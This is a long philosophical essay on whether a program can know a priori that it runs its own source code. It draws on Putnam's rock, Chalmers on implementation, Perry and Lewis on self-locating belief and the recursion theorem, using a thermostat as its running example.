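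Suppose we score X in the same way when it states a probability *p* for world A after receiving Y. If it values the total score of all its instances, it should maximise 90 log *p* + 100 log(1 − *p*), and the best value is 90/190, or 0.47. If it values the average score over all the instances in each world, it should maximise 0.9 log *p* + 0.1 log(1 − *p*), and the best value is 0.90. Averaging over only the instances that receive Y gives 0.5. The best probability therefore depends on what the program values, which the programmer still has to decide. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, develops an updateless approach to problems of this kind and applies it to the presumptuous philosopher.

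### A theory that starts from the observer's state

The commenter's argument begins with what is inside a program and ends with a claim about the reality that contains it. The physicist Markus Müller's theory also begins with the observer, but treats the surrounding world as something to explain. He presents it in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of an article in *Foundations of Physics*. He thinks physics should give priority to the question "What should I expect to experience next?" over "What is the case in the world?".

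The theory has two postulates. The first is that everything about an agent at a given moment depends on its *self state*, an abstract pattern of information. For a human, this might be something like the pattern of connections in the brain. The second is that the self state changes at random, with probabilities that match the predictions of a universal method of induction, one that extends past regularities into the future and works in a very wide range of environments. Müller thus treats induction, usually a way of forming beliefs about the future, as the law that determines what happens to an agent.

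In his simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of zeros and ones, and each step adds one digit. The probabilities come from a hypothetical computer that can run any program and is given one whose digits are chosen by coin tosses. A particular program of *n* digits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so patterns that a short program can produce are more likely than patterns that need a long one. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the probability that this computer prints 1 next, given that it has printed the string so far. After a long run of *k* ones, the probability of a zero is typically around 1/*k*.

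These assumptions do not include an external world, but Müller proved that an agent in the bit model may still come to have experiences as if it lived in one. Suppose a computer could simulate a process μ, which may include random events, and the shortest program for it is K(μ) bits long. With probability at least 2 to the power −K(μ), the agent's chances will in the long run become those of a being inside a world that runs according to μ. This minimum is about a million times greater when the shortest program is 100 bits long than when it is 120 bits long. Müller thinks this explains why we find ourselves in a world with simple laws.

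Müller addresses the problem of weighing instances by pointing out that counting copies requires an extra principle of indifference, which physics does not supply. In his view, an agent with many copies is the self state they share, rather than one copy that doesn't know which it is. Suppose that the instances of X receiving Y in world A will next receive 18, and those in world B will next receive 40. Under Müller's theory, the program should expect whichever reading better continues the pattern in its own state. If there are 90 copies in A, it makes no difference whether there are 100 in B or a billion. He uses the same reasoning to argue that nobody should expect the experiences of a Boltzmann brain, a brain-like object with false memories that forms by chance in a large enough universe, even if such objects far outnumber ordinary brains.

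One could argue that the 2011 inference is neutral because step 5 is true under both realism and something like Müller's theory, but step 5 means different things in the two cases. If realism is true, an instance of X receiving Y is part of an independent world that contains the program. On Müller's theory, the program can treat itself as part of an emergent world, but this is only a very good approximation, because no world fundamentally contains any agent. The argument works only if we read "reality" in Carnap's thin, empirical sense, and in that sense the inference was already neutral without Müller's theory.

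The theory offers a version of the inference for people who reject the usual kind of realism, but it is not an idealist version. Müller denies that the theory is a form of idealism, despite its name, because consciousness plays no part in its postulates. He says it does not claim that the world is unreal, only "that it is not fundamental". People who use this version have to accept the second postulate, which is at least as bold as the assumption of an external world. The theory is also unfinished. In the bit model an agent can never forget anything, which Müller considers unrealistic, and he is still looking for a version of the theory without this defect. A program also could not simply calculate its prospects from its own state, because no algorithm can compute the probabilities exactly.

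If Müller is right, even the agreement between Carnap's geographers has limits. His theory and ordinary physics should make the same predictions about mountains and thermostats, provided that an algorithm can calculate the probabilities physics gives for any experiment. Their predictions differ in stranger cases, such as his example of someone running a simulated world who places a giant pink rabbit next to the house of an inhabitant, Charlie. A realist who accepts that Charlie has experiences will say that she is about to see a rabbit. Müller says that the figure on the screen will react to a rabbit, but that Charlie herself will most probably go on experiencing her world without one, because nothing in her self state makes a rabbit likely. An outside observer could never check this, since the figure on the screen behaves the same way on both accounts. But Charlie's next experience would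 support one prediction or the other, and Carnap's criterion requires only that such an experience be conceivable.

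## Is there a fact about which program a thing is running?

In the 2011 thread, quen_tin denied that the premise "I am an instance of X" is a factual claim, which a program gets right or wrong. He or she argued that something is an algorithm only because someone decides to view it as one, and that this person also decides what its inputs and outputs are and where the machine ends. Someone could decide, for example, that the word processor on a computer includes the fingers typing on it, and that the molecules in those fingers do part of the calculation.

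Another participant answered that being an algorithm is like being an integer, and that 5 is an integer whether or not anyone notices. A third pointed out that this missed the objection. Even if 5 is an integer regardless of observers, the number of things on a table depends on whether we count a pair of shoes as one thing or two. quen_tin had claimed that matching an algorithm to a lump of silicon involves this kind of choice. If so, the thermostat's premise is true only relative to someone who reads its chip in a certain way, and its conclusion about reality depends on a mind.

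### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

The philosopher John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, raised the same objection about brains. Engineers can build a computer out of almost anything, he noted, because it only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Trained pigeons could provide those states, though nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle argued that anything would then count as a computer. Some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him had the same structure as the word processor Wordstar, so by the usual definition the wall was running Wordstar, and a big enough wall would be running every program. He thought the deeper problem was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". For example, a voltage in a chip is a 1 only because people use it as a 1, whereas the chip's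 mass doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

Searle did not explain how to find Wordstar in a wall, but Hilary Putnam had already given a method in *Representation and Reality* (1988), in his proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out the proof and replies to it. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. A simple traffic light, for example, is an automaton with three states that changes from red to green, green to amber, and amber back to red.

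Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation from its surroundings always reaches it. This lets us match a rock's states to those of a traffic light. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock passes through one set of states in the first minute, s1, another in the second, s2, and so on up to s7, and none of these sets overlap. We then count the rock as red whenever it is in s1, s4 or s7, green in s2 or s5, and amber in s3 or s6.

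| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| State of the automaton | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

Each time the rock is in the red group, it is in the green group a minute later, and the other rules hold too. By this standard, the rock has been running the traffic light program. If we group its states differently, the rock runs Putnam's own example during the same seven minutes, a two-state machine that alternates between A and B.

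If this is all it takes to run a program, "I am an instance of X" is true of both the thermostat and the rock. One rock would be enough for reality to contain an instance of almost any program, so a program would learn almost nothing by concluding that reality contains an instance of X.

### What a real implementation has to get right

Chalmers objects that the table records only what happened. A working traffic light that is red *would* turn green next, whatever the weather. But if a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to none of the groups. The automaton's rules may also cover states that never come up. Suppose the light has a fourth state, flashing, which it stays in after a fault. Nothing in the grouping makes it true that if the rock were in the flashing state, it would stay there. Some critics object instead that a group like "s1, s4 or s7"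 is artificial. Chalmers does not rely on this, because he sees no objective line between natural and artificial states that could support the objection.

Chalmers then shows that a rock could easily meet even this demand. It needs a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever position it is put. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and a scratch could be the dial. With the dial at 1, we group the clock's states so that they follow the traffic light's normal cycle. With the dial at 2, we count them all as flashing. Every rule now holds, including the rules for states that don't occur. Chalmers concludes that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. He traces this problem to the automata, since a machine without inputs can only go through a fixed sequence, like a wind-up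 toy.

The clock and dial can't implement a thermostat, because a thermostat has inputs, and they would go through the same states whether the reading was 17 or 25. But suppose an object gives the right outputs for every series of inputs, and we add a dial and a memory that records all its inputs. Each series of inputs then leaves the object in a different state, so we can again group the states to fit any automaton with the same inputs and outputs. Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs zero whatever it receives. With a dial and a memory added, it also implements a machine that tests whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this type.

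He solves this by requiring the states to have parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of values, and the rules specify how each value depends on the others and on the input. An implementation needs a separate physical region for each value, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require. In the thermostat's chip, one region stores the reading, another stores the threshold, and a third controls the heater. If the second region stored 20 instead of 18, the third would behave differently at a reading of 19. Searle's wall almost certainly has no regions related in this way.

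One can still cheat in principle by making every region record the previous state of every region. But with three regions, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, so the object would soon be too large to fit in the universe. Chalmers thinks that such an object would not be running the program even if it could exist, but he admits that his definition doesn't exclude it.

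### What the reply leaves open

The 2011 argument may need less than a full implementation. "An instance of X receiving Y" could just mean that the steps X takes on Y occur somewhere. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a version of Putnam's result limited to such a *trace*, the series of states an automaton goes through on one run. If a trace is enough, the rock again counts as running the program. But a trace is too little for a program that claims to know its source code. A faulty thermostat whose last line prints "on" below 18 degrees and "on" otherwise goes through the same steps at 17 degrees as the working one, although their texts differ. If the working thermostat knows its own text, it also knows what it would do at 25. Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened therefore seems right for this purpose, whatever its merits as a theory of minds.

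Even on Chalmers's account, one object can run many programs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions a device that performs either of the logical operations AND and OR, depending on what uses its output. Suppose the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the device performs AND. If low means 1, it performs OR, because the output is low whenever at least one input is low. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that the theories designed to exclude rocks still permit a weaker form of Putnam's result, in which the laws of nature would allow a system to implement different complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts that observers can choose among several correct descriptions, but holds that whether each one is correct is an objective matter. So there can be a fact about whether the thermostat is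 running program X even if X is not the only program it is running.

There are even more programs to choose from if we distinguish them by their source code. If a programmer adds a comment to the thermostat's code, the interpreter ignores it, so the text changes but the causal structure of the calculation need not. Chalmers translates a program in an ordinary programming language into a combinatorial-state automaton to derive the conditions for running it, so texts with the same translation have the same conditions. To say which of these texts the machine is running, we have to look at which file someone loaded into it. That is an objective fact, but it is partly about the machine's past.

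A more serious problem is how to limit which physical states can be matched to which computational states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers what happens if we may translate a neural network's states into any variables before checking whether it has the causal structure of an algorithm. Under minimal conditions, every neural network then implements every algorithm, even though the check covers what would have happened if things had been different. Chalmers blocks such translations by requiring each part of the computational state to have its own physical region. He concedes that this may be too strict, since many computers move data around in memory while they run, and he leaves the exact condition open.

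The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes another way to exclude the rock, proposed by Anderson and Piccinini (2024). A physical state must carry exactly as much information about the coming steps of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock fails this test because its states carry too much. Both s1 and s4 count as red, but anyone who knows that the rock is in s4 also knows that this is the second red of the morning and that only one more is to come.

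Searle expected repairs like these and thought they would probably rule out the wall, but he denied that they helped with the deeper problem. He wrote that we might discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but that nothing functions as a chair unless someone uses it or regards it as one. The dispute continues. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats computation as a description that depends on an observer, while *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) defends computational structures that do not depend on one.

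However, Searle concedes nearly everything the commenter needs for the 2011 argument. He allows that we could find a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as a text editor running on a computer. The commenter could give up the word "algorithm" and say that reality contains a pattern of events with the causal structure of X, without settling whether that pattern should be called a computation.

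### Is a lookup table the same program?

Participants in the thread also disagreed about how finely to distinguish programs. One held that a lookup table is just one extreme in a range of ways to get from inputs to outputs. A chess program that stored a move for every possible position would be enormous, but this participant saw no reason not to call it a computation.

Suppose the thermostat's sensor reports temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees in steps of 0.1. There are 401 possible readings, so a programmer could replace the rule `t < 18` with a table of 401 entries, of which the first 180 are "on". Nobody could tell the two thermostats apart by their behaviour. (If the output depended on the last ten readings, the table would need about 10²⁶ entries.) Are they running the same program?

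The rule and the table compute the same function, and for many purposes that is what matters. But knowing one's code means knowing more than one's function. The thermostat can work out the 401 outputs from its rule, but it can't tell from the outputs alone whether a rule or a table produced them. The code also shows what changes to it would do. Changing 18 to 20 in the rule alters the output for twenty readings, while changing one entry in the table alters it for only one.

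The difference is clearer when a program describes itself. Suppose the thermostat also displays its own source code when someone types "code". We then replace the program with a lookup table that answers every input as the program did, so typing "code" still displays the original program's source code. That reply was true when the program gave it, but it is false when the table does. If we counted the two as one program because they have the same inputs and outputs, there would be no answer to whether that program describes itself correctly. The claim that a program knows its own source code therefore makes sense only if we distinguish programs by more than what they compute.

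Chalmers distinguishes automata whose states have no parts from automata whose states do. If states have no parts, a giant table may count as implementing every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. If they have parts, the rule and the table implement different automata, because their regions affect one another in different ways.

### From code to physical events

Even if it is an objective fact that a certain chip is running X, a program can know X without knowing what a chip is. The LessWrong post *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes this problem for any reasoner that has to form hypotheses about the physical world from its own data. The thermostat's data are numbers, while a physical theory is about things like voltages. The post calls a claim connecting the two a *bridge hypothesis*.

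The post's example is an imaginary reasoner called Cai, which sees a sequence of colours in groups of four: cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta, and so on. Cai believes that it is the middle tile in a grid of nine. Each tile is black, white or grey, and the four colours in a group come from the four tiles next to Cai. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen:

| | How tiles produce colours | How tiles change |
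|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with several further rules and exceptions |
| Hypothesis B | The same, except that grey looks cyan when it is to the north | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

A has the simpler bridge and B the simpler physics. They imply different arrangements of tiles now and different colours later, so Cai cannot treat the bridge as just a choice of words. It also has to weigh the complexity of the bridge against that of the physics. If Cai doesn't penalize complicated bridges, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms are each connected by a special rule to some elaborate experience. This is the problem of Putnam's rock from the program's point of view. If Cai allows only the simplest bridges, it will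 conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

Cai would still lack the bridge if it had its own source code. The post notes that a reasoner cannot explicitly represent all of itself, although by the recursion theorem a program can at least reconstruct its whole text. The post imagines an AI that looks at its own transistors through a microscope and sees positive and negative voltages. The AI would still need a hypothesis about which voltage is a 1. Similarly, the thermostat's text contains the instruction to print "on", but a program needs further information to connect that instruction with a current in a wire and a warmer room. A quine leaves the same kind of gap because it omits its interpreter.

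A programmer could write the bridge into the code as a fixed rule. The post argues against this because programmers are not certain how a machine's data arise from physical events, and preventing the machine from revising the rule would not make its certainty reasonable. The rule may also become false when someone changes the hardware. The 2011 conclusion avoids part of this difficulty because it is so unspecific. The thermostat can conclude that *something* in reality is an instance of X receiving Y without identifying the physical events involved. It needs a bridge to conclude anything more about them.

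### How much neutrality is left?

On the loosest view, any grouping of states will do, so a realist and an idealist can both accept that the rock contains the traffic light. The conclusion is as neutral as the commenter hoped, but only because accepting it commits them to almost nothing.

Chalmers's view gives the conclusion some content and, I think, keeps it neutral in the everyday sense of "reality". The realist and idealist engineers can settle whether the thermostat is running X by changing the readings, altering one region of the chip at a time, and watching what happens. They will expect the same results but disagree about what makes it true that the chip *would* have responded otherwise. The realist will cite the nature of the chip, and the idealist will cite the order of possible perceptions. A Kantian can join them, as long as the claim is about the world of appearances.

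Other views make the premise depend on more than how the chip currently works. On the *mechanistic* account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of computing. If a fault makes the thermostat print "off" at 17 degrees, Chalmers's view implies that it is no longer running X, whereas on the mechanistic account it can still be running X, but badly. The engineers can agree about this too, if they agree about what the thermostat is for.

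On the *semantic* account, a thing computes only if its states represent something. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* defends a version on which laptops compute and hurricanes do not, because hurricanes lack semantic properties. Some philosophers who hold such views add that what a state represents depends partly on its surroundings. Suppose two identical chips receive the number 17, one from a thermometer and the other from a humidity gauge. On this view they may be in different computational states, so "I am receiving Y" involves a claim about the world outside the program. A program could not be sure of that claim from its code and the number alone.

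Searle's view is the worst one for the commenter, because he thinks a machine runs a program only relative to its users. The conclusion then depends on minds, though this isn't idealism, since Searle thinks the physics of the chip doesn't depend on anyone. He makes one exception, for a person who consciously works through the steps of long division. She is following a procedure whether or not anyone else interprets her that way, and her following it explains what she writes down. The commenter had argued that an algorithm is better placed than a human being to say what it is. If Searle is right, only the human being can truthfully say "I am carrying out this algorithm" without relying on someone else's interpretation.

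## How does the program know the code is its own, and is that a priori?

Suppose that Searle is wrong, and that there is a fact about which program a thermostat is running. The thermostat could still be mistaken about that fact, even with a complete program text in its memory. Let *c* be the text of the four-line thermostat program, which switches the heater on below 18 degrees. It is easy to confuse two claims about *c*:

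- Code *c*, given the input 16, outputs "on".
- I am running code *c*.

The claim about the input 16 is a mathematical truth, given the rules of Python. Anyone who has *c* and knows those rules can deduce it, and it would be true even if no machine had ever run *c*. The identity premise, "I am running code *c*", is true of the thermostats that run *c* but false of the engineer who studies it.

No deduction from *c* alone can establish the identity premise. The thermostat with the outdated string actually uses a threshold of 20, but when it fills the gap in its string, the result is *c*, the complete and correct text of the 18-degree program. It therefore holds exactly the same text as a sound thermostat that really runs *c*. If "I am running *c*" could be validly deduced from *c*, the faulty thermostat could make the same deduction and reach a false conclusion from true premises, which is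 impossible for a valid deduction.

Analysing the text more closely would not help. A programmer could make each thermostat check whether a program with the text in `code` would end up holding exactly that text. The faulty thermostat would pass because *c* does reproduce itself, even though the thermostat is running a different program.

At 19 degrees, the faulty thermostat predicts that it will output "off" but then outputs "on". At 16 degrees, it correctly predicts "on". Its predictions fail only at readings from 18.0 to 19.9, so in a house that stays below 18 degrees, it could run all winter without making a wrong prediction.

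### The shopper and the two gods

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979) describes a case similar to that of the patient who does not recognise her own medical file. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess".

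An *indexical* is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in his explanation. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have looked in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had come to believe that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. A programmer could tell a thermostat that the one at 12 Mill Lane runs *c*, but the thermostat would still need to know that it was the one at 12 Mill Lane.

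Perry might not have realized that he was making the mess even if he had seen himself. He imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which he sees his reflection and takes it for another shopper. He could point and say truly, "He is making a mess", and then push his cart faster to catch the man. Case's robot could make the same mistake in front of its mirror if it copied down its own mechanism without an error but took it for another robot's.

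Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is *locating beliefs*. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them. To describe such cases, Perry distinguishes the state a believer is in from what the believer believes by being in that state. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, which leads them to check their carts, but they believe different things, because each belief is about the shopper who holds it. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

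The thirty thermostats in the landlord's flats could all contain the line "I am running *c*". If someone has changed the threshold in one of them, its line is false and the other twenty-nine are true, although all thirty thermostats are in the same state.

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) uses an imaginary world of two gods to rule out the explanation that Perry simply lacked some ordinary information, such as whose sack was torn. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows exactly which possible world is theirs, and so knows every proposition that is true there, but neither knows which god he is. If a god found out that he was the one on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, but it would not be a fact that distinguishes one possible world from another, because he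 already knew all of those.

Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He calls this knowledge *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". The identity premise seems to be of this kind. Two thermostats, one running *c* and the other running the 20-degree text, could each store both texts and a complete description of the building. Neither could tell from this information which thermostat it was.

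Lewis also explains how someone might escape from such ignorance. He borrows Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is. If his reading eventually convinces him that exactly one person is seeing what he now sees, and that this person is Lingens on the sixth floor, he can conclude that he is Lingens and is on the sixth floor. He can draw this conclusion because he already has a belief about himself, that *he* is seeing these things.

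A thermostat could do the same. If it knows that the room with the 18-degree thermostat is at 15 degrees and the other room is at 25, it can tell from a reading of 15 which thermostat it is. It could also wait for a reading of 19 and observe whether the heater comes on. Both are good ways to learn the identity premise, but they use inputs, and the 2011 commenter wanted the program to have this knowledge before it received any.

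### Being written in and being justified

The programmer can write the identity premise, that this code is the program's own, into the program so that it is present before the first input. This explains where the belief comes from, but not what justifies it.

Suppose the programmer also writes "An engineer serviced the boiler in March" into the thermostat. The thermostat holds this information independently of its inputs, but it would be odd to say that it knows this a priori, because the support for the statement is still experience: somebody else saw the engineer do it. Conversely, if a program receives a mathematical proof as input and checks every step, its justification for the theorem need not depend on experience. So "independently of its inputs" has to apply to the whole justification, and it should exclude support from the programmer's observations.

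If a programmer types the stored string by hand and then writes that it is the program's own text, she knows this because she compared the two and found that they matched, so her knowledge is a posteriori. The thermostat's case is less clear, because it did not look at anything.

A *reliabilist* holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Suppose a factory generates the stored strings automatically and gets one in ten thousand wrong. According to the reliabilist, the sound thermostats know that they are running the code they hold, and the faulty one has a justified but false belief. But if a programmer supplies the strings and forgets to update them half the time, even her sound thermostats don't know this, because they are right only by luck. The faulty thermostat's prediction at 16 degrees is also true only by luck, since it follows from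 a false premise, and most epistemologists would not count it as knowledge.

The reliabilist has to decide how to describe the process being assessed. The same process may be reliable when described as "strings from this factory" but unreliable when described as "strings from this factory on the day of the software update". She also has to say which reliable processes yield *a priori* justification. If all those without inputs do, the date of the boiler service again counts as a priori.

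An *internalist* thinks that justification depends only on what is available from the believer's own point of view. *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* describes an extreme version, on which two people with the same conscious experience have *warrant* (whatever makes it right to hold a belief) for the same beliefs. A thermostat presumably has no conscious experience, so the nearest equivalent is what it has stored. The sound and faulty thermostats have stored the same text and the same statement that the text is their own, so the internalist must treat them alike until a reading between 18.0 and 19.9 exposes the fault. Perhaps both are justified, because they have no reason to doubt the statement, or perhaps neither is, because they have no reason to trust it.

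As *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* points out, an extreme internalist must explain how warrant is a guide to truth. The thermostats make this hard to do. If a factory produced a thousand faulty thermostats for every sound one, each would have just as much justification as if the proportions were reversed.

The philosopher Tyler Burge offers a third option, which he calls *entitlement*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that a person can have an entitlement without being able to understand or recognise it, so young children and animals can have warranted beliefs about what they see even though they cannot defend them. Burge was writing about creatures with beliefs, so applying his idea to thermostats extends it. A defender of entitlement could say that the sound thermostat may rely on the text in `code` without proving that its memory works, and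 that the faulty one may do so too, just as a person may trust her eyes when someone is deceiving her. The faulty thermostat would lose the entitlement if it kept relying on the text after the heater came on at 19 degrees.

Burge's view of memory seems at first to support the claim that the premise is a priori. A mathematician at the twentieth step of a proof relies on her memory of the third, but we do not usually say that her theorem rests on evidence about her memory. Malmgren reports in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge calls memory in this role *purely preservative*, because it keeps a belief available and "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". Burge thinks the same of the perception involved in accepting what others tell us. A statement that a programmer writes into a program is rather like something she tells it, so we might hope that the program could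 accept it a priori.

However, a process that only preserves justification can't make an empirical justification a priori. If the programmer knows the string matches because she compared the two on her screen, the thermostat's warrant still depends on that comparison.

The word "I" raises another difficulty. The programmer knows that a particular program holds its own text, but the thermostat is supposed to know this about itself. If someone pastes the line "The text in `code` is my own" into another program, the line may become false even though its wording is unchanged. Perry describes the same problem in Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke with his belief states unchanged. One of them, which amounted to "I am a young man", had become false.

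I think entitlement best explains why a program may use the identity premise without first defending it. But the 2011 argument needed a premise whose support does not depend on experience, and entitlement does not give the commenter one.

### Does the recursion theorem remove the risk?

A programmer can avoid the faulty thermostat's mistake by building the program as the recursion theorem describes. The proof guarantees that the resulting program *e* obtains exactly the text *e* whenever an interpreter runs it correctly. A thermostat able to do enough mathematics could prove this about *e* without using any input. But to apply the result, it would need the premise "This is a correct run of *e*", which contains the identity premise and adds that the machine is running the program correctly.

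That claim can be false in several ways. The second line of the thermostat program relies on Python to turn a double percent sign into a single one. An interpreter that failed to do this would store a text with one extra character. A memory fault could also change the stored text after the second line has run. In the usual character encoding, a single wrong bit can turn an 8 into a 9, which would change 18 to 19.

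The predictions can also be wrong when the stored text is right. If the interpreter treated `<` as "less than or equal to", the heater would come on at exactly 18.0 degrees, although under Python's normal rules the output should be "off". The thermostat could repeat its calculation to look for such errors, but it would be using the same interpreter and memory.

The theorem therefore moves the risk of error from the programmer's typing to the interpreter and the memory, which make far fewer mistakes than people who edit strings by hand. It also changes the kind of support the premise has, because a proof replaces some of the proofreading.

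A rationalist, who thinks reason can give us knowledge independently of experience, might say that the remaining risk is harmless. A tired accountant may add seven and five and get thirteen, but we do not conclude that arithmetic is a posteriori. Mathematicians have accepted proofs that depend on long computer calculations since the 1970s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Tyler Burge* notes that Burge extended his account of testimony to such proofs. If a mathematician can rely on a computer without giving up a priori knowledge, perhaps a program can rely on its own interpreter.

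I think this reply works for "Code *c*, given the input 16, outputs 'on'", but not for the identity premise. The claim about *c* is like "seven and five make twelve": a computer in good working order is better at finding the answer, but the answer would still be true if every computer broke down. "This is a correct run of *e*" is a claim about the condition of a particular machine, so a fault in that machine can make the claim false, as well as making the thermostat bad at judging it. The recursion theorem cannot rule out such a fault, because it is about programs, not the hardware that runs them.

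### "I am here now" and the metre stick

If the identity premise is a claim about a particular machine, it is *contingent*, meaning that it could have been false. David Kaplan gave an example of a contingent truth that can be known a priori, though philosophers once generally assumed that whatever we know a priori must be necessary. His example, "I am here now", is true whenever somebody says it, and the speaker does not need to look around to know it. It is contingent because she could have stayed at home.

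Perhaps the identity premise is both contingent and a priori, as in Saul Kripke's example of the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. Someone who fixes the length of a metre as the bar's length at a certain time can know, without measuring it, that the bar was one metre long at that time. This truth is contingent because the bar could have been longer then if someone had heated it.

The obvious candidate, "I run the code I run", is too weak because it is true of anything that runs code, whatever the code is. We get closer to Kripke's example if the thermostat uses "K" as a name for whatever code it is running. "I am running K" is then contingent, since the programmer could have installed something else, and the thermostat can know it without any input. But the thermostat can't learn from the name what the text of K is, such as whether the threshold is 18 or 20. Similarly, someone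 who defines the metre by the bar still has to measure the bar with a ruler to learn that it is about 39.37 inches long. For the thermostat, the corresponding discovery is that K is *c*, and the faulty thermostat would be wrong about that.

"I am running K" is one of several claims of this kind. A thermostat that can form such claims is right whenever it concludes "I am running now" or "Some program is running". These resemble human thoughts such as "I am now thinking", which Burge calls self-verifying. A more informative example is "I am running a program that has led me to hold the text *c*". As long as its memory works, the thermostat can know this without using any input, and the claim rules out all the chess programs and word processors that never store *c*. But the claim is true of both the sound thermostat and the faulty one, so it does not imply "I am running *c*".

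A programmer could try to close the gap by stipulating that "I", in this program, means whatever runs the text in `code`. "I am running the text in `code`" would then be true by definition, as the commenter hoped. In the faulty thermostat, however, "I" would now refer to the 18-degree program. The thermostat's prediction "At 19 degrees I will output 'off'" would be true of that program but useless for the heater that the thermostat actually controls. Perry makes a similar point with the belief "I am de Gaulle". If he had held it, he would have looked in his own cart on learning that de Gaulle was making a mess, but he still would not have been de Gaulle.

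Kaplan's example also depends on the speaker being present when the sentence is used. People used to record "I am not here now" on their answering machines, which was false while they were recording it but true when a caller heard it. A programmer likewise writes a line on one occasion and the program uses it on others, so a line that was true of the program on her screen may be false of the program in the thermostat.

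### What a computer cannot misidentify

Some statements about oneself seem to leave no room for the faulty thermostat's mistake. After a collision, a cyclist might see a scraped arm in the tangle and wrongly think it is hers. But if she feels a pain and says "I am in pain", she can't be right that someone feels this pain and wrong about who it is. Ludwig Wittgenstein noticed this difference, and Sydney Shoemaker later described statements of the second kind as having *immunity to error through misidentification*.

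In *From Machines To The First Person*, Shen argues that computers can have this immunity too. In Shen's example, each computer in a network stores its own name in a field called "my name" and announces "I crashed" if it stops working properly. When computer *a* receives a report that *b* has crashed, it has to look up *b* in a list, and an error in the list might lead it to take over the work of *c* instead. When *a* itself crashes, it doesn't have to look anything up, so, in Shen's view, it cannot mistake another computer's crash for its own.

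This is right as long as the wiring is normal. If a technician connected the fault signal of *b* to the reporting routine of *a*, then *a* would output "I crashed" when *b* had crashed. A computer would indeed have crashed, but the message would identify the wrong one. Philosophers have imagined similar cases in which a person's nerves are connected to someone else's legs, and they disagree about how many human judgements are immune to this kind of error however the nerves are connected.

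Under normal wiring, "I am receiving 17" is immune to error through misidentification, because the thermostat does not first find out that some program is receiving 17 and then identify that program as itself. "I am running *c*" is not immune, because the thermostat has a description of a program and takes it to be a description of itself, which is where the faulty thermostat goes wrong. A program can therefore be mistaken about the two premises of the 2011 argument in different ways, although the commenter treated them as equally safe.

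Shen also describes an amnesiac computer, which has lost the contents of its "my name" field. It can still report "I crashed", because the report does not use the name. But if it finds an error in a shared file and the log shows that *a* wrote the file last, it will send a message telling *a* to correct the error, without recognising that it is itself *a*. Perry makes the same mistake in the supermarket, where the trail of sugar plays the role of the log. Computers on this network ignore messages addressed to any name other than the one in their field, so the amnesiac computer would also ignore its own message.

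For Shen, a computer's knowledge that it is *a* consists in having "a" in that field and in how it responds to the field. Nothing similar is true of the knowledge that *a* is *a*. A programmer could apply the same method to source code by leaving out the sentence "I am running the text in `code`" and making the thermostat consult `code` whenever it predicts its own behaviour. The thermostat would then rely on the identity premise without stating it. Its prediction for 19 degrees would still be wrong if the field contained the wrong text.

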